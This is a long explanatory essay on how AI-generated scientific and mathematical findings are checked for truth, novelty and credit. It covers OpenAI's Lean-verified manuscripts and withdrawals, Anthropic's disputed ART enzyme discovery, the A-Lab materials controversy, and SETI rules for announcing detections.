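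The paper and its Lean code do not match everywhere. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026) explains that an estimate in the paper requires m + 4 derivatives, while the Lean code uses m + 5. Elsewhere, a bound in the code has a term missing from the paper. Bastounis and his colleagues constructed a simpler example in which an AI model corrected a false factorisation while translating an argument into Lean. Lean accepted the corrected version without checking the original argument.

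The formal estimate needs an extra derivative, so it assumes a smoother function and appears to be a weaker claim than the one in the paper. If the Lean proof reaches the final theorem from this weaker claim, the theorem is still proved, but Lean hasn't checked the paper's own version of the estimate. A mathematician who wants to use the estimate in other work should use the formal version or check the written one by hand.

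### The release of 6 October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, in 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it published results on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. Mathematicians were already arguing about whether companies should publish such work before people have checked it.

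Lean had checked some of the results but not most. After an update the next day, 300 of the 719 remaining main results, or about 42 percent, had a formal version. Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third, perhaps because it counts results differently. Checking the other 419 depended on human readers. OpenAI warned in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

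Within a day of releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI had withdrawn three and corrected 14. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts, on a question in algebraic geometry. The other two relied on a construction from the first, so OpenAI withdrew them too.

Very probably none of the three withdrawn results had a Lean proof. Actu Alt Plus implies this when it explains that computer checking failed to prevent the withdrawals because Lean had not covered part of the release. The error also suggests it, because Lean would have rejected a step that depended on a wrong sign. If the model had proved the same theorem in Lean by a correct route, OpenAI could have repaired the manuscript instead of withdrawing it.

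The 17 changed manuscripts make up 2.4 percent of the release. That is a minimum for the share with errors, since nobody can read 722 research papers in a day. The manuscripts can also fail together. One error invalidated three of them, and two families of results accounted for 10 of the 17 changes. The next manuscripts to formalise should probably be those on which the most others depend.

The number of attempts matters again for the results without formal proofs. Suppose the model produced wrong proofs for many of the 4,000 problems, and a filter less reliable than Lean determined which proofs were published. The remaining errors would tend to be the ones the filter was worst at detecting, and human readers may find them hard to notice too.

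### Why experiments have no proof assistant

A proof assistant works because a mathematical proof contains everything that bears on whether it is correct, which an experimental paper does not. The claim that neutrinos had traveled faster than light depended on an optical cable that was not properly connected, and the analysis included no statement about that cable. Software could have confirmed that the reported speed followed from the recorded times, but it would not have detected that those times were wrong.

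*RSI for Science* contrasts theorem checkers with the tests available in empirical fields, which are noisy, slow, expensive and sometimes destroy the sample. Repeating such a test changes the odds that a claim is true, but never settles it the way Lean settles a theorem. Scientific claims also extend beyond the data. A rule found in one range of temperatures or energies usually implies something about other ranges, and held-out data can't test those implications under conditions no one has measured yet.

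Parts of an experimental paper can still be checked exactly. Software can recompute the statistics, confirm that the code ran, match reported numbers to their source files and prove that some programs meet their specifications. These checks would have caught many of the integrity defects in *Into the Unknown*, but not the interference from microwave ovens at Parkes.

| | AI reviewer | Planted signals | Proof assistant |
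|---|---|---|---|
| What it can establish | That a model found, or didn't find, a fault | What share of a known kind of signal the search recovers | That a formal statement follows from its axioms |
| What it can miss | Faults that the models share or can't see in the material | Every kind of signal that nobody planted | A formal statement that means something else |
| What people still have to do | Follow up uncertain verdicts and measure both kinds of error | Make the plants realistic and varied | Read the statement and its definitions |
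| Where it works | Almost anywhere | Where people can imitate the effect convincingly | Mathematics and parts of computing |

Ding and colleagues similarly conclude that automated checking as a whole has become much better at certifying answers to questions with a definite procedure for answering them, but has barely improved on the most valuable questions, which have no such procedure. They cite a benchmark in which agents tried to rediscover published findings from start to finish. Only about 20 percent of the attempts passed, and most of the failures lacked the scientific core of the original paper.

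Fast checks are most useful for deciding which surprising experimental findings deserve slower ones. An AI reviewer can rank the candidates, and planted signals can show how many real ones it ranks too low. Someone then has to test the few that remain at the telescope or in the laboratory.

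## Whether a finding is new, and how it was made

A laboratory test may show that a finding is true, but it can't show that the finding is new or that an AI system made it. These claims need separate evidence, but headlines tend to combine them. The title of *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, implies that the enzyme system exists, that it is new to science and that Claude discovered it.

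| Question | Evidence that bears on it | Who usually has that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true? | Experiments, or a formal proof | Anyone who can repeat the test |
| Is it new? | Earlier papers and unpublished work | Specialists in the field |
| Did the AI system make it? | Records of the training, the instructions and the run | The organisation that ran the system |

Evidence about what the AI system contributed is the hardest for outsiders to get, because most of it belongs to a company that would like the system to be credited with the finding.

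### The search for new enzymes

Anthropic announced the finding on 23 September 2026, as the first result from its new biology laboratory. Its scientists had been looking for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain that they used language models because ordinary software sorts DNA sequences by features that people chose in advance, so it misses other oddities. An expert reading the sequences might notice these, but no expert can read a whole database.

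The team gave Claude a single brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems among 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input. One agent planned and carried out each task while another reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. The "950 agents" in the news reports were 949 separate sessions. The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

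The finding came from a side investigation. An agent was reading the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme when it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Constantin adds that the agent counted the repeats, looked for similar arrangements in known systems and checked for earlier papers before writing up the finding.

Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs mainly in bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and has three parts: the reverse transcriptase, a partner gene beside it, and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. The row resembles a CRISPR array, which is part of a bacterial defence system and stores short pieces of DNA from past viruses between its repeats. The bacterium copies these pieces into RNA guides, which lead a cutting enzyme to any matching DNA. Scientists have adapted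 this mechanism to edit genes. ART has none of the cas genes that accompany CRISPR arrays and encode the cutting enzyme.

Human scientists did all the laboratory work. They found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one bacteriophage, these made up as much as 8 percent of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, which suggests that the repeats have a function. But the team had not shown that the enzyme was active or that it acted on these RNAs, and they did not know what ART does for the virus. Nobody has shown that ART can edit genes.

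The DNA pattern is therefore real, and anyone with the sequences can check it. The claim that the three parts work together as a system is weaker, because the main evidence for it is that they are next to each other.

Some biologists objected to calling this a discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) describes a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The history of CRISPR supports this argument. Researchers first noticed its repeats in 1987 and took about two decades to demonstrate their purpose, although someone had to notice the repeats before anyone could investigate what they were for.

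### Who knew about the repeats

Anthropic acknowledged that the enzyme itself was not new. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that earlier studies had identified it in a jumbo phage, a bacteriophage with an unusually large genome. Anthropic claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the array and the partner protein as parts of the same system.

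Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed even that. His team had found the enzymes in 2022 and nicknamed them "jumbotrons", but had not published its work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports that he told The New York Times the team had known about the repeats for more than a year. He later told CNN, "It is essentially the same finding," according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He meant the same genes in the same viruses, not merely similar proteins.

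Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". Both statements can be true. Scientists normally judge novelty against the published record, and the agent that searched the literature could not have found unpublished work. The evidence so far suggests that ART was new to the literature, but some researchers who studied such enzymes may already have known about it. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems", although he may have meant the enzymes rather than the repeats.

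### What Mestre did and did not allege

Mestre had used Claude heavily in his research. He kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these enzymes in a private Claude account, and Claude could also read parts of his team's Google Drive and Slack messages through extensions. He worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later models.

Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and he said he could not show that it had reached the agents. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies. Some coverage went further. The title of Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026) refers to an allegation of a "stolen scientific discovery", but in the interview itself Mestre says he cannot tell whether Claude drew on his unpublished research.

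Anthropic said that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Outsiders cannot verify either claim.

The overlap between the findings is weak evidence of a leak. An agent that had learned about the repeats from Mestre's files would probably have noticed them, but an agent that hadn't might have noticed them too, since the pattern was visible in the raw sequence and at least one human team had already seen it. Yoon and colleagues also traced the agent's observation to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA, which suggests that the agent recognised the pattern instead of recalling a description of it. Something in the training could still have made the agent more likely to look there.

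Mestre's point about human direction is easier to assess, because Anthropic's accounts differ. In its post, Anthropic limited the scientists' involvement to "the initial prompt and the lab work". The preprint describes a search that ran without people, followed by a second phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

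People had also chosen the enzyme family, and Mestre pointed out that experts had already computed the dataset. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists. It is probably fairest to say that an agent noticed the repeats without anyone pointing to them, during a search that experts had designed, and that experts then directed the work to find out what the repeats were. Mestre said he would call the result AI-assisted science even if Claude had reached it independently of his work.

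### Records that could settle the dispute

Different records would answer different parts of the dispute:

- **Whether the findings are the same.** A neutral biologist could compare the Copenhagen team's dated drafts and lists of genes with the preprint, under a promise of confidentiality if the team still wants to publish first.
- **Whether the work was in the training data.** An auditor could search the data for the word "jumbotron", for passages from the drafts and for the gene lists. The settings on the team's accounts would show what it had agreed to share.
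- **Whether agents saw the work during the search.** Complete logs of the 949 sessions would list every file, database and web page that an agent opened.
- **How much people steered.** The exact brief, its earlier versions and any previous searches would show whether somebody had hinted at repeats or at jumbo phages.

Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team shared anything about the repeats. If that model found ART, the team's information was not necessary for the finding. If it failed, that would be only weak evidence that the information was necessary, since an older model may be less capable.

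In mid-October, nobody outside the two teams could yet compare their evidence, because the Copenhagen work was unpublished. Anthropic had posted its preprint on 11 October on bioRxiv, a server for biology papers that have not been peer reviewed. Mestre had stopped using Claude. He wanted AI companies to ask researchers for explicit consent and to separate the data a model reads while answering from its training data. He also wanted users to be able to audit which connected services an agent can reach, which would have made his own question much easier to answer.

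### How known materials came to look new

Nobody disputes that the repeats in the ART case exist, whereas the dispute over the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, was about whether the machine had correctly identified what it made. da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, recount that in 2023 the A-Lab's developers reported 41 new inorganic compounds in under three weeks, a success rate of 71 percent. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the work on X. He then reanalysed the results with Leslie Schoop and other colleagues, and they concluded that none of the compounds was new.

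The A-Lab mixed and heated powders, then identified the products by X-ray diffraction. X-rays scatter off the regularly spaced atoms in a crystal and produce peaks at particular angles. In Rietveld refinement, software calculates the pattern of peaks that a proposed structure should give and adjusts the structure until the calculated pattern fits the measured one. A good fit is evidence for the proposed structure only if other plausible structures would fit worse.

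In many cases, a known material would have produced nearly the same X-ray diffraction pattern as the A-Lab's target. The computer predictions that supplied the targets assumed that every element occupied its own fixed positions in the crystal. In real materials, two similar metals often share the same positions at random, which chemists call disorder. If a target has metals A and B in strict alternation, and a known material has the same atoms in the same places but with A and B mixed at random, the two produce nearly the same strong peaks. The alternation adds some extra peaks, which are often weak, and only those peaks distinguish the new compound from the known one.

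The ordered and disordered structures both predict the strong peaks, so those peaks have a likelihood ratio close to one and barely help to tell the structures apart. Software that scores the overall fit can therefore accept the ordered structure even when the extra peaks it predicts are missing. The critics found that many of the supposed new compounds would be known ones if their structures were disordered, and that some of the automated fits were poor. A chemist would have looked for the missing peaks and compared the pattern with known disordered materials.

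Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, replied that the aim had been to demonstrate what an autonomous laboratory could do, and he accepted that a person could analyse the diffraction data better. He reasonably defended the robotics, since the machine had planned and carried out the syntheses, but not the claim that the materials were new, which had attracted the attention. *Nature* later published a correction in which the authors revised the paper and acknowledged its limitations.

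The A-Lab case also shows how a novelty check can fail even when the literature search is perfect. If the analysis assigns the wrong structure to a known material, a search for that structure will find no match, and the mistake will look like a discovery.

### Proofs that were right but not fully credited

The proof assistant Lean had checked the proofs of the ten mathematical results that OpenAI published in August 2026, so the theorems were true. But Lean doesn't check who first had an idea, so this didn't show whether the results were new.

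In *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Howlett reports complaints about two of the results. One improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces with very many dimensions. Its proof depended on an argument that Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, had published with a collaborator in 2016, but the paper presented the argument as its own. Miller accused OpenAI of deliberately "running roughshod" over earlier work and said the pattern pointed to research misconduct.

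The other result concerned groups, which are sets of mathematical objects that combine according to certain rules. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, meaning that simpler groups can approximate it closely in a particular way. OpenAI's model proved that at least one group is not. The proof's key step combined ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper. Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology, who co-wrote both papers, called the proof "creative and at the same time elementary".

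In this case, the theorem was new but combined existing ideas, as much human mathematics does. Combining them in a way nobody else had managed is a real achievement. But the fact that these ideas already existed contradicted the claim in OpenAI's announcement that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". OpenAI later made the wording more accurate.

It is harder to say whether anyone acted deliberately. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at the University of Cambridge who also criticised the announcement, said that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the ideas in the paper, and he blamed the publicity around it. In his view, the problem with the soficity result was exaggeration more than plagiarism, while the missing credit to Miller was a fault in the paper.

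A model might have learned Miller's argument from his paper and reproduced it without citing him, or it might have worked the argument out independently. Miller should get credit in either case, because authors are expected to look for earlier work and cite it. But which one happened matters a lot for judging what the model can do, since recalling an argument and seeing where it applies is a useful ability, but a different one from inventing an argument.

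### What a provenance record should contain

Provenance is the record of the data, code, prompts and decisions that produced a finding. A good record lets someone who was not there work out what the AI system contributed.

| Record | What a checker can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Data, with versions and who prepared them | Whether the answer was already there, and how far people had narrowed the search |
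| Exact model version and when its training ended | Whether the model could have learned the finding from earlier work |
| Prompts, standing instructions and tools | How much the operators hinted, and what the agents could look up |
| Code, random seeds and logs | Whether the reported numbers came from the work described |
| Discarded runs and candidates | How large the search was, and whether somebody picked the best of many attempts |
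| Human choices, with names and dates | Who selected the problem and the result, and who deserves credit |

Anthropic's preprint covers some of this unusually well. It states that ART was one of 19 reports drawn from thousands of candidates, so readers can see how selective the announcement was. They would also need to know about any earlier searches that produced nothing.

Human choices are probably the easiest part of the record to lose. Software can log each command an agent runs, but not a conversation in which two scientists decide that one of the agent's 19 reports is worth six months in the laboratory, so somebody has to write that decision down at the time. A record written after a dispute starts will be less complete, and people will have reasons to remember their own part as larger.

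### Checking a result without being able to repeat the search

Outsiders can often check a result from a closed model, one they cannot download and inspect, without having to trust the company that owns it. For example, a biologist can look for ART's repeats in a phage genome, and a mathematician can run a formal proof through Lean on a laptop.

OpenAI's ten results came from a model still in internal development, as did its much larger release in October. Nobody outside the company could give that model the same problems again to see how often it succeeded. The published proof would be the same whether the model succeeded once in two attempts or once in a thousand, so the proof alone doesn't show how reliable the model is.

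Access to a model solves part of this problem. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes giving Claude Opus 5, which is generally available, the raw files from two standard chemical tests and a two-sentence prompt. Claude returned its analyses in 23 and 19 minutes and estimated purity at 96.4 percent, compared with the laboratory's 96.33 percent. Someone with the files and the prompt could repeat the task. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the wording would vary from run to run, and the sensible test is to repeat the task many times and count how often the answer is right.

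Even then, users can't see what the model learned in training, which is the central question in both Mestre's case and Miller's. Anyone can run and study a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public, but its developers often keep the training data private. Companies also retire old versions of the models they sell access to, after which customers can't repeat the run.

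A laboratory deciding whether to delegate its next search to agents needs these records, because it has to know how much of the last success came from the agents and how much from the experts around them. A biologist can find out what ART does without them.

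## When and how to announce a finding

Antony Hewish's group had no rules to follow when it kept quiet about the first pulsar in 1967. SETI researchers have since agreed on some, and the rules address a problem that also arises when an AI agent reports something surprising. Announcing a finding too early may spread a false claim, but waiting keeps the evidence from people who could test it, and the news may get out anyway.

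### The rules of 1989 and 2010

A post-detection protocol is an agreed rule for what discoverers do between a possible detection and its announcement. The first was the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989), meant mainly to prevent premature claims. There had already been false alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Averting 'E.T.' Fraud* warned at the time that enthusiasts could "embarrass themselves and the whole SETI enterprise".

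Under the 1989 rules, a discoverer would first check that extraterrestrial intelligence was the most plausible explanation. It would then privately tell the other signatories, so they could look for the signal from other sites, and inform its national authorities. The signatories were not to announce anything until they knew whether the evidence was credible. The discoverer would then notify astronomers worldwide, the Secretary-General of the United Nations and seven other international bodies, and would have the privilege of making the first public announcement.

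The private round made independent confirmation easier to get, but each group that hears about a candidate also makes a leak more likely.

In 2010 the academy's SETI researchers adopted a shorter version, which appears in the SETI Institute's *Protocols for an ETI Signal Detection*. It dropped the private round and the notice to national authorities. Discoverers were to check a candidate at more than one facility, through more than one organisation, or both. They had no duty to disclose checks in progress, and the rules stated that "there should be no premature disclosures pending verification". They were also supposed to answer journalists promptly and honestly, which would be hard to do without disclosing too early if a journalist asked whether they were checking a signal.

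The SETI League (2010), an organisation of amateur and professional searchers, was the first to sign. It pointed out that the rules did not bind scientists or their organisations.

### The Declaration of June 2026

The current rules are in the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), which carries the date 1 June 2026. In the order in which a discoverer would need them, the main ones are:

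1. Try to confirm the detection, ideally through several facilities and more than one organisation, using different instruments and methods.
2. There is no duty to disclose these checks before confirmation. But it may be necessary to talk about them to dispel rumours, and anything speculative needs a clear label.
3. If a candidate that has already become public turns out not to be extraterrestrial, announce this promptly and clearly.
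4. If the detection is confirmed, promptly tell the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General.
5. Produce a peer-reviewed report with the data, the analysis and the results of the checks.
6. Store the data in at least two repositories in different parts of the world, keep tamper-proof records, and share the methods and code.
7. Send no reply before international consultations, through the UN and similar bodies, have reached an outcome.

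The ban on premature disclosures no longer applies, so a team can discuss a candidate finding while still checking it, as long as the team makes clear what it doesn't know.

Confirmation requires a consensus of the investigators involved and "a degree of certainty judged by the discoverers to be credible". Not specifying a number is sensible, since no statistical threshold rules out artefacts, but it leaves the discoverers to judge their own finding. It is also unclear whether they should wait for peer review, which can take months, before making the prompt announcement.

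The rule on replies is unfinished too. In 1989 the academy promised a separate agreement on how the international consultations would work, and its SETI committee drafted one in 1995. The 2026 text again includes a promise of a separate agreement.

These rules are voluntary. Garrett, Denning and colleagues, who led the revision, explain in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025) that the new Declaration has no signatories because they wanted everyone in the field to share responsibility for it. It therefore covers researchers who would never have signed, but no observatory has formally promised to follow it.

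The academy's press release (International Academy of Astronautics, 2026) describes the revision as involving more than 350 researchers and practitioners. This overstates their involvement, because Garrett and colleagues invited more than 350 people to comment on the August 2025 draft, but only 30 completed the main survey. Of those who gave a rating, over 70 percent gave the draft 8 or more out of 10. The academy's SETI committee then approved the final text, and *A new version of the SETI protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2026) reports a very high approval rate among voters.

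### If the discoverer is a machine

The Declaration asks discoverers to judge whether the evidence is credible and gives them the chance to announce the discovery first. Researchers may also decline interviews. These provisions make sense for people and institutions, and the Declaration does not mention discoveries made by AI. If an AI agent found a signal, its operator would presumably count as the discoverer.

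Even so, the text does not require a person to look at a candidate before an agent posts it online, and it is unclear whether a second agent's agreement would count as confirmation. Two agents that analysed the same recording with similar models would not be using different instruments and might not be using different methods, even though they might seem to satisfy the first rule because different organisations run them.

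The revisers considered AI mostly as a source of deepfakes and automated misinformation. They also used ChatGPT to help summarise the comments they received.

### Why candidates become public early

The false alarm of June 1997 tested the first set of rules. While the team waited for its target star to rise again, several members read the protocol and found that they were still at the first step, checking the signal. No government official had called, but a science reporter from *The New York Times* called in the middle of the morning because somebody had tipped him off. Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute confirmed that the team was checking a promising candidate and suggested that the reporter call back in three hours. By then the team had traced the signal to the SOHO satellite.

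Shostak concluded in Air & Space that the protocols "aren't particularly useful in real life". He argued that scientists don't need a rule requiring them to check a signal, and that a rule about telling the world is pointless because the news will get out within hours, which is days or weeks before anyone can confirm the signal. He expected the public to hear about more signals that look good and then fail.

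News of a possible discovery can leak before the scientific paper comes out. Michael Garrett, the Manchester astrophysicist who chairs the International Academy of Astronautics' SETI committee, told Cooper (2026), in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI*, that this happened with blc1, the signal from Proxima Centauri, which appeared in *The Guardian* first. The 2010 rule against premature disclosures was already in force. Garrett added that news of the first gravitational wave had leaked too, and that even a small group finds it hard to keep such a secret.

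Garrett still thinks the rules are worth having, partly because he expects the discoverer to be an outsider. More and more telescopes survey large parts of the sky, and somebody looking for something else may notice an anomaly. That person may never have dealt with a false alarm and might post the discovery on social media before anyone has confirmed it.

This answers half of Shostak's criticism well. His own team had rejected signals for years and needed no reminder to check one, but an astronomer who studies exploding stars might need it, and so might the operator of an AI agent that finds an odd signal in an archive. The 2026 text largely concedes his point about secrecy, because it deals with what a team should do once rumours have started.

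Most of the other reasons for revising the rules were changes since 2010. The old text was mainly about radio signals, whereas researchers now also look for laser flashes and the waste heat of very large structures. It also predates today's social media. Garrett worries that unverified claims could cause confusion or panic, and that discoverers could face harassment. The Declaration therefore makes institutions responsible for protecting their researchers and for keeping the public informed when a researcher prefers not to.

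Garrett also told Cooper that "every dataset, every line of analysis code" would become public after a confirmed discovery. The Declaration is a little weaker. It says discoverers should share their data and code, but it only encourages open-access publication of the verification data. These parts of the rules are untested because nobody has ever confirmed a detection.

### Scoring a claim on the Rio Scale

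Once a candidate is public, people want to know how seriously to take it. Iván Almár and Jill Tarter proposed a way to tell them at a meeting in Rio de Janeiro in 2000. The IAA SETI Permanent Committee's *Rio Scale* explains that they borrowed the idea from the Torino Scale, which rates an asteroid by the damage it could do and the probability that it will hit the Earth. The Rio Scale runs from 0 to 10:

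score = Q × δ

Q measures how much the discovery would matter if it were real, and δ (delta) measures how credible it is, from 0 to 1. In the IAA SETI Permanent Committee's *Rio Scale Calculator* (2003), the user sets Q by choosing the kind of signal, how it was found and its distance. The kinds of signal range from a message aimed at Earth down to traces of technology with no message. The user then picks one of five levels of credibility, from "obviously fake or fraudulent" to "absolutely reliable".

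Forgan, Wright and colleagues, in *Rio 2.0*, later revised the scale. In their version, three ratings determine the credibility: whether others can study the signal and observe it again (A), how sure the investigators are that the instrument didn't produce it (B), and how likely it is to be a technosignature (C). Two formulas combine them:

J = A + B + C − 20

δ = 10^((J − 10)/2)

Sheikh and colleagues used this version to score blc1. They gave it a Q of 7, which is fairly high because a transmitter at the nearest star would be relatively easy to investigate. The three ratings were 6, 8 and 1, which makes J −5, but they give it as 0, presumably because they treat that as the minimum. With J at 0, δ is 10⁻⁵ and the score is 7 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.00007, which rounds to 0. Using −5 would make the score even smaller.

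A score of 0 was the right message for the public, but it conveys very little. If the three ratings had added up to 28 out of 30, J would be 8 and δ would be 0.1, a one-in-ten chance that the signal was extraterrestrial. Such a signal would be one of the most exciting candidates SETI has ever had, yet it would score only 0.7 out of 10. A one-in-a-thousand candidate and an obvious fake would both round to 0. Scientific American reported that most of the detections Forgan and colleagues tried also scored 0. Sheikh and colleagues suggest a logarithmic scale, which would separate candidates whose chances differ by factors of ten.

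Critics have also called the scale subjective. *Rebuttal to deconstructing the Rio scale* argues that it is a way to explain detections to journalists and the public, and compares it with the Richter scale. That comparison is too generous, because seismologists calculate a magnitude from measurements of ground motion, whereas the Rio Scale depends on expert opinion. Two experts could reasonably give the same signal quite different scores. But the scale does require them to state separately how important a claim would be and how likely it is to be true, a distinction often missing from headlines.

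### The Pearl Harbor hoax

The scale was first used during a live investigation on 7 December 2002. The SETI League received an email that gave a position in the sky and a frequency, and reported "Intelligence" in the signal. The sender had already telephoned the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico, where Tarter was observing. She was suspicious and declined to redirect the world's largest telescope without some credible verification, so she referred him to the League, whose members had 119 small stations.

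*SETI Sneak Attack* (Shuch, 2003) describes how the score changed. Shuch, who ran the League at the time, began with a 1 because he knew nothing about the sender. The score rose to 2 after the sender answered his questions and offered a recording. In a long email, the sender then claimed to have been repairing a satellite dish outside Pearl Harbor. A friend with military equipment in Puerto Rico had supposedly confirmed the signal, and the sender put its source 5,047 light years away. When a colleague asked Shuch to assume all this was true, the score came to 4, or "moderate" importance.

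The new details also gave the League's members more to check:

- A 48-foot dish can locate a source only to within about a degree, but the sender had given its position thousands of times more precisely.
- Measuring the distance from Hawaii and Puerto Rico, as the sender claimed to have done, would have required antennas several kilometres wide.
- At the stated time, that part of the sky was on the horizon as seen from Hawaii.
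- The date was the anniversary of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Meanwhile, the position came into view of one member's station after another, and none of them detected anything. The League exposed the claim as a fraud within about twenty hours. The score reached 0 about three days after the first email, when the sender denied writing any of the messages.

The episode is better evidence for the value of quick checks by people who know the subject than for the Rio Scale, though Shuch believes it validated the scale. This is because the score only summarised what those people were willing to assume at each stage, and it was highest when they assumed that an unverified story was true. An AI agent's report can be as detailed as that story, and its details should also be tested rather than treated as reasons for confidence.

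The League also had the advantage of a private mailing list. It had restricted the list to registered stations after a hacker broke into it in 1998 and posted a false detection, so members could criticise the new claim there without publicising it.

### Publishing proofs before people have checked them

OpenAI did almost the opposite when it released 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026. People had not checked all of them, and Lean had checked fewer than half of the main results.

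OpenAI had consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and AI (AGMAI), a panel of mathematicians, in the preceding weeks. According to *OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account that draws on reporting by *Nature*, OpenAI said it was following the group's advice of 29 September. AGMAI had advised publishing without waiting for people to verify the results, or even to understand them all. The group was more reserved about whether OpenAI had followed this advice, and left that for mathematicians to judge.

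Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London supported early release, arguing that it is a waste for people to keep trying to prove a theorem that somebody else has already proved. While a company keeps a solution private, other people may still be working on the problem.

Other mathematicians complained that OpenAI had beaten them to results they were working on. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut asked why the company had to release hundreds of solutions at once. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, regretted that some people might have to end their projects early, but still considered the release a momentous event in the history of mathematics.

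Buzzard's argument depends on the theorem having been proved. That was certain for the results Lean had checked, but not for the rest. A mathematician who gives up a project because of a manuscript that turns out to be wrong loses something too.

Even so, early release is easier to defend for a proof than for a radio signal, because readers can check a proof from the text alone, so publishing it helps get it checked. The SETI rules would also have allowed OpenAI to discuss unconfirmed results if it labelled them clearly and corrected them promptly, which it largely did. The main drawback was that mathematicians had to do the remaining checks without having agreed to.

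AGMAI warned instead that closed, in-house models could create a two-tier system in which company laboratories race ahead and other mathematicians lose touch with their own subject. Checking every manuscript before release would not have solved that problem.

### Handing results to "shepherds"

OpenAI changed its approach later in October, when it announced three more results. One disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain hard computing problems take to solve. Another proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns the behaviour of waves. The third was about the quantum theories that describe particles and forces.

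*OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not seek academic credit for its internal models' discoveries. The company described the models' texts as "a form of raw research data" that scientists would have to turn into understanding. It had therefore asked outside experts, often those whose work the models had built on, to act as "shepherds". Each would gather a group to work through a result and write it up.

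The plan addresses several complaints about the earlier release. Somebody who knows the field takes responsibility for explaining each result, and the people whose ideas the model used are more likely to get credit. Three results are also much easier to absorb than several hundred.

OpenAI's approach resembles the private round in the 1989 SETI rules, but a SETI discoverer was supposed to tell every signatory, whereas OpenAI chooses its shepherds. The company acknowledged that this influences who gets involved first and "creates asymmetry of information". A young researcher outside the chosen group may learn about a result after others have taken the best follow-up problems.

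The shepherds can also delay publication. OpenAI put some of the material online, but the physics group held back the AI-written text and decided to write its own account. That may well produce a better paper, but until it appears, physicists outside the group can't check the argument, and some may be working on a problem the model has already solved, which is the waste Buzzard wanted to avoid.

### Findings that are dangerous if true

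Publishing a false discovery wastes people's time, but publishing a true one can also do harm. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

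Anthropic and OpenAI had told the US government about the encryption weaknesses their models found, and had consulted it about what to disclose and when. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the companies restricted access to the findings, did not name any affected algorithm and would not give exact dates for the discoveries. Both that article and Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026) report that the companies will not publish their methods.

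The case for this restraint is that attackers could use the methods immediately, whereas replacing the cryptography in every bank, browser and phone takes years. A replacement already exists in post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers and relies on different mathematics. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect the US government's standards for it, and they planned to move their own systems to it by mid-2027, several years sooner than they had intended. Users can also switch to it without knowing how the attacks work.

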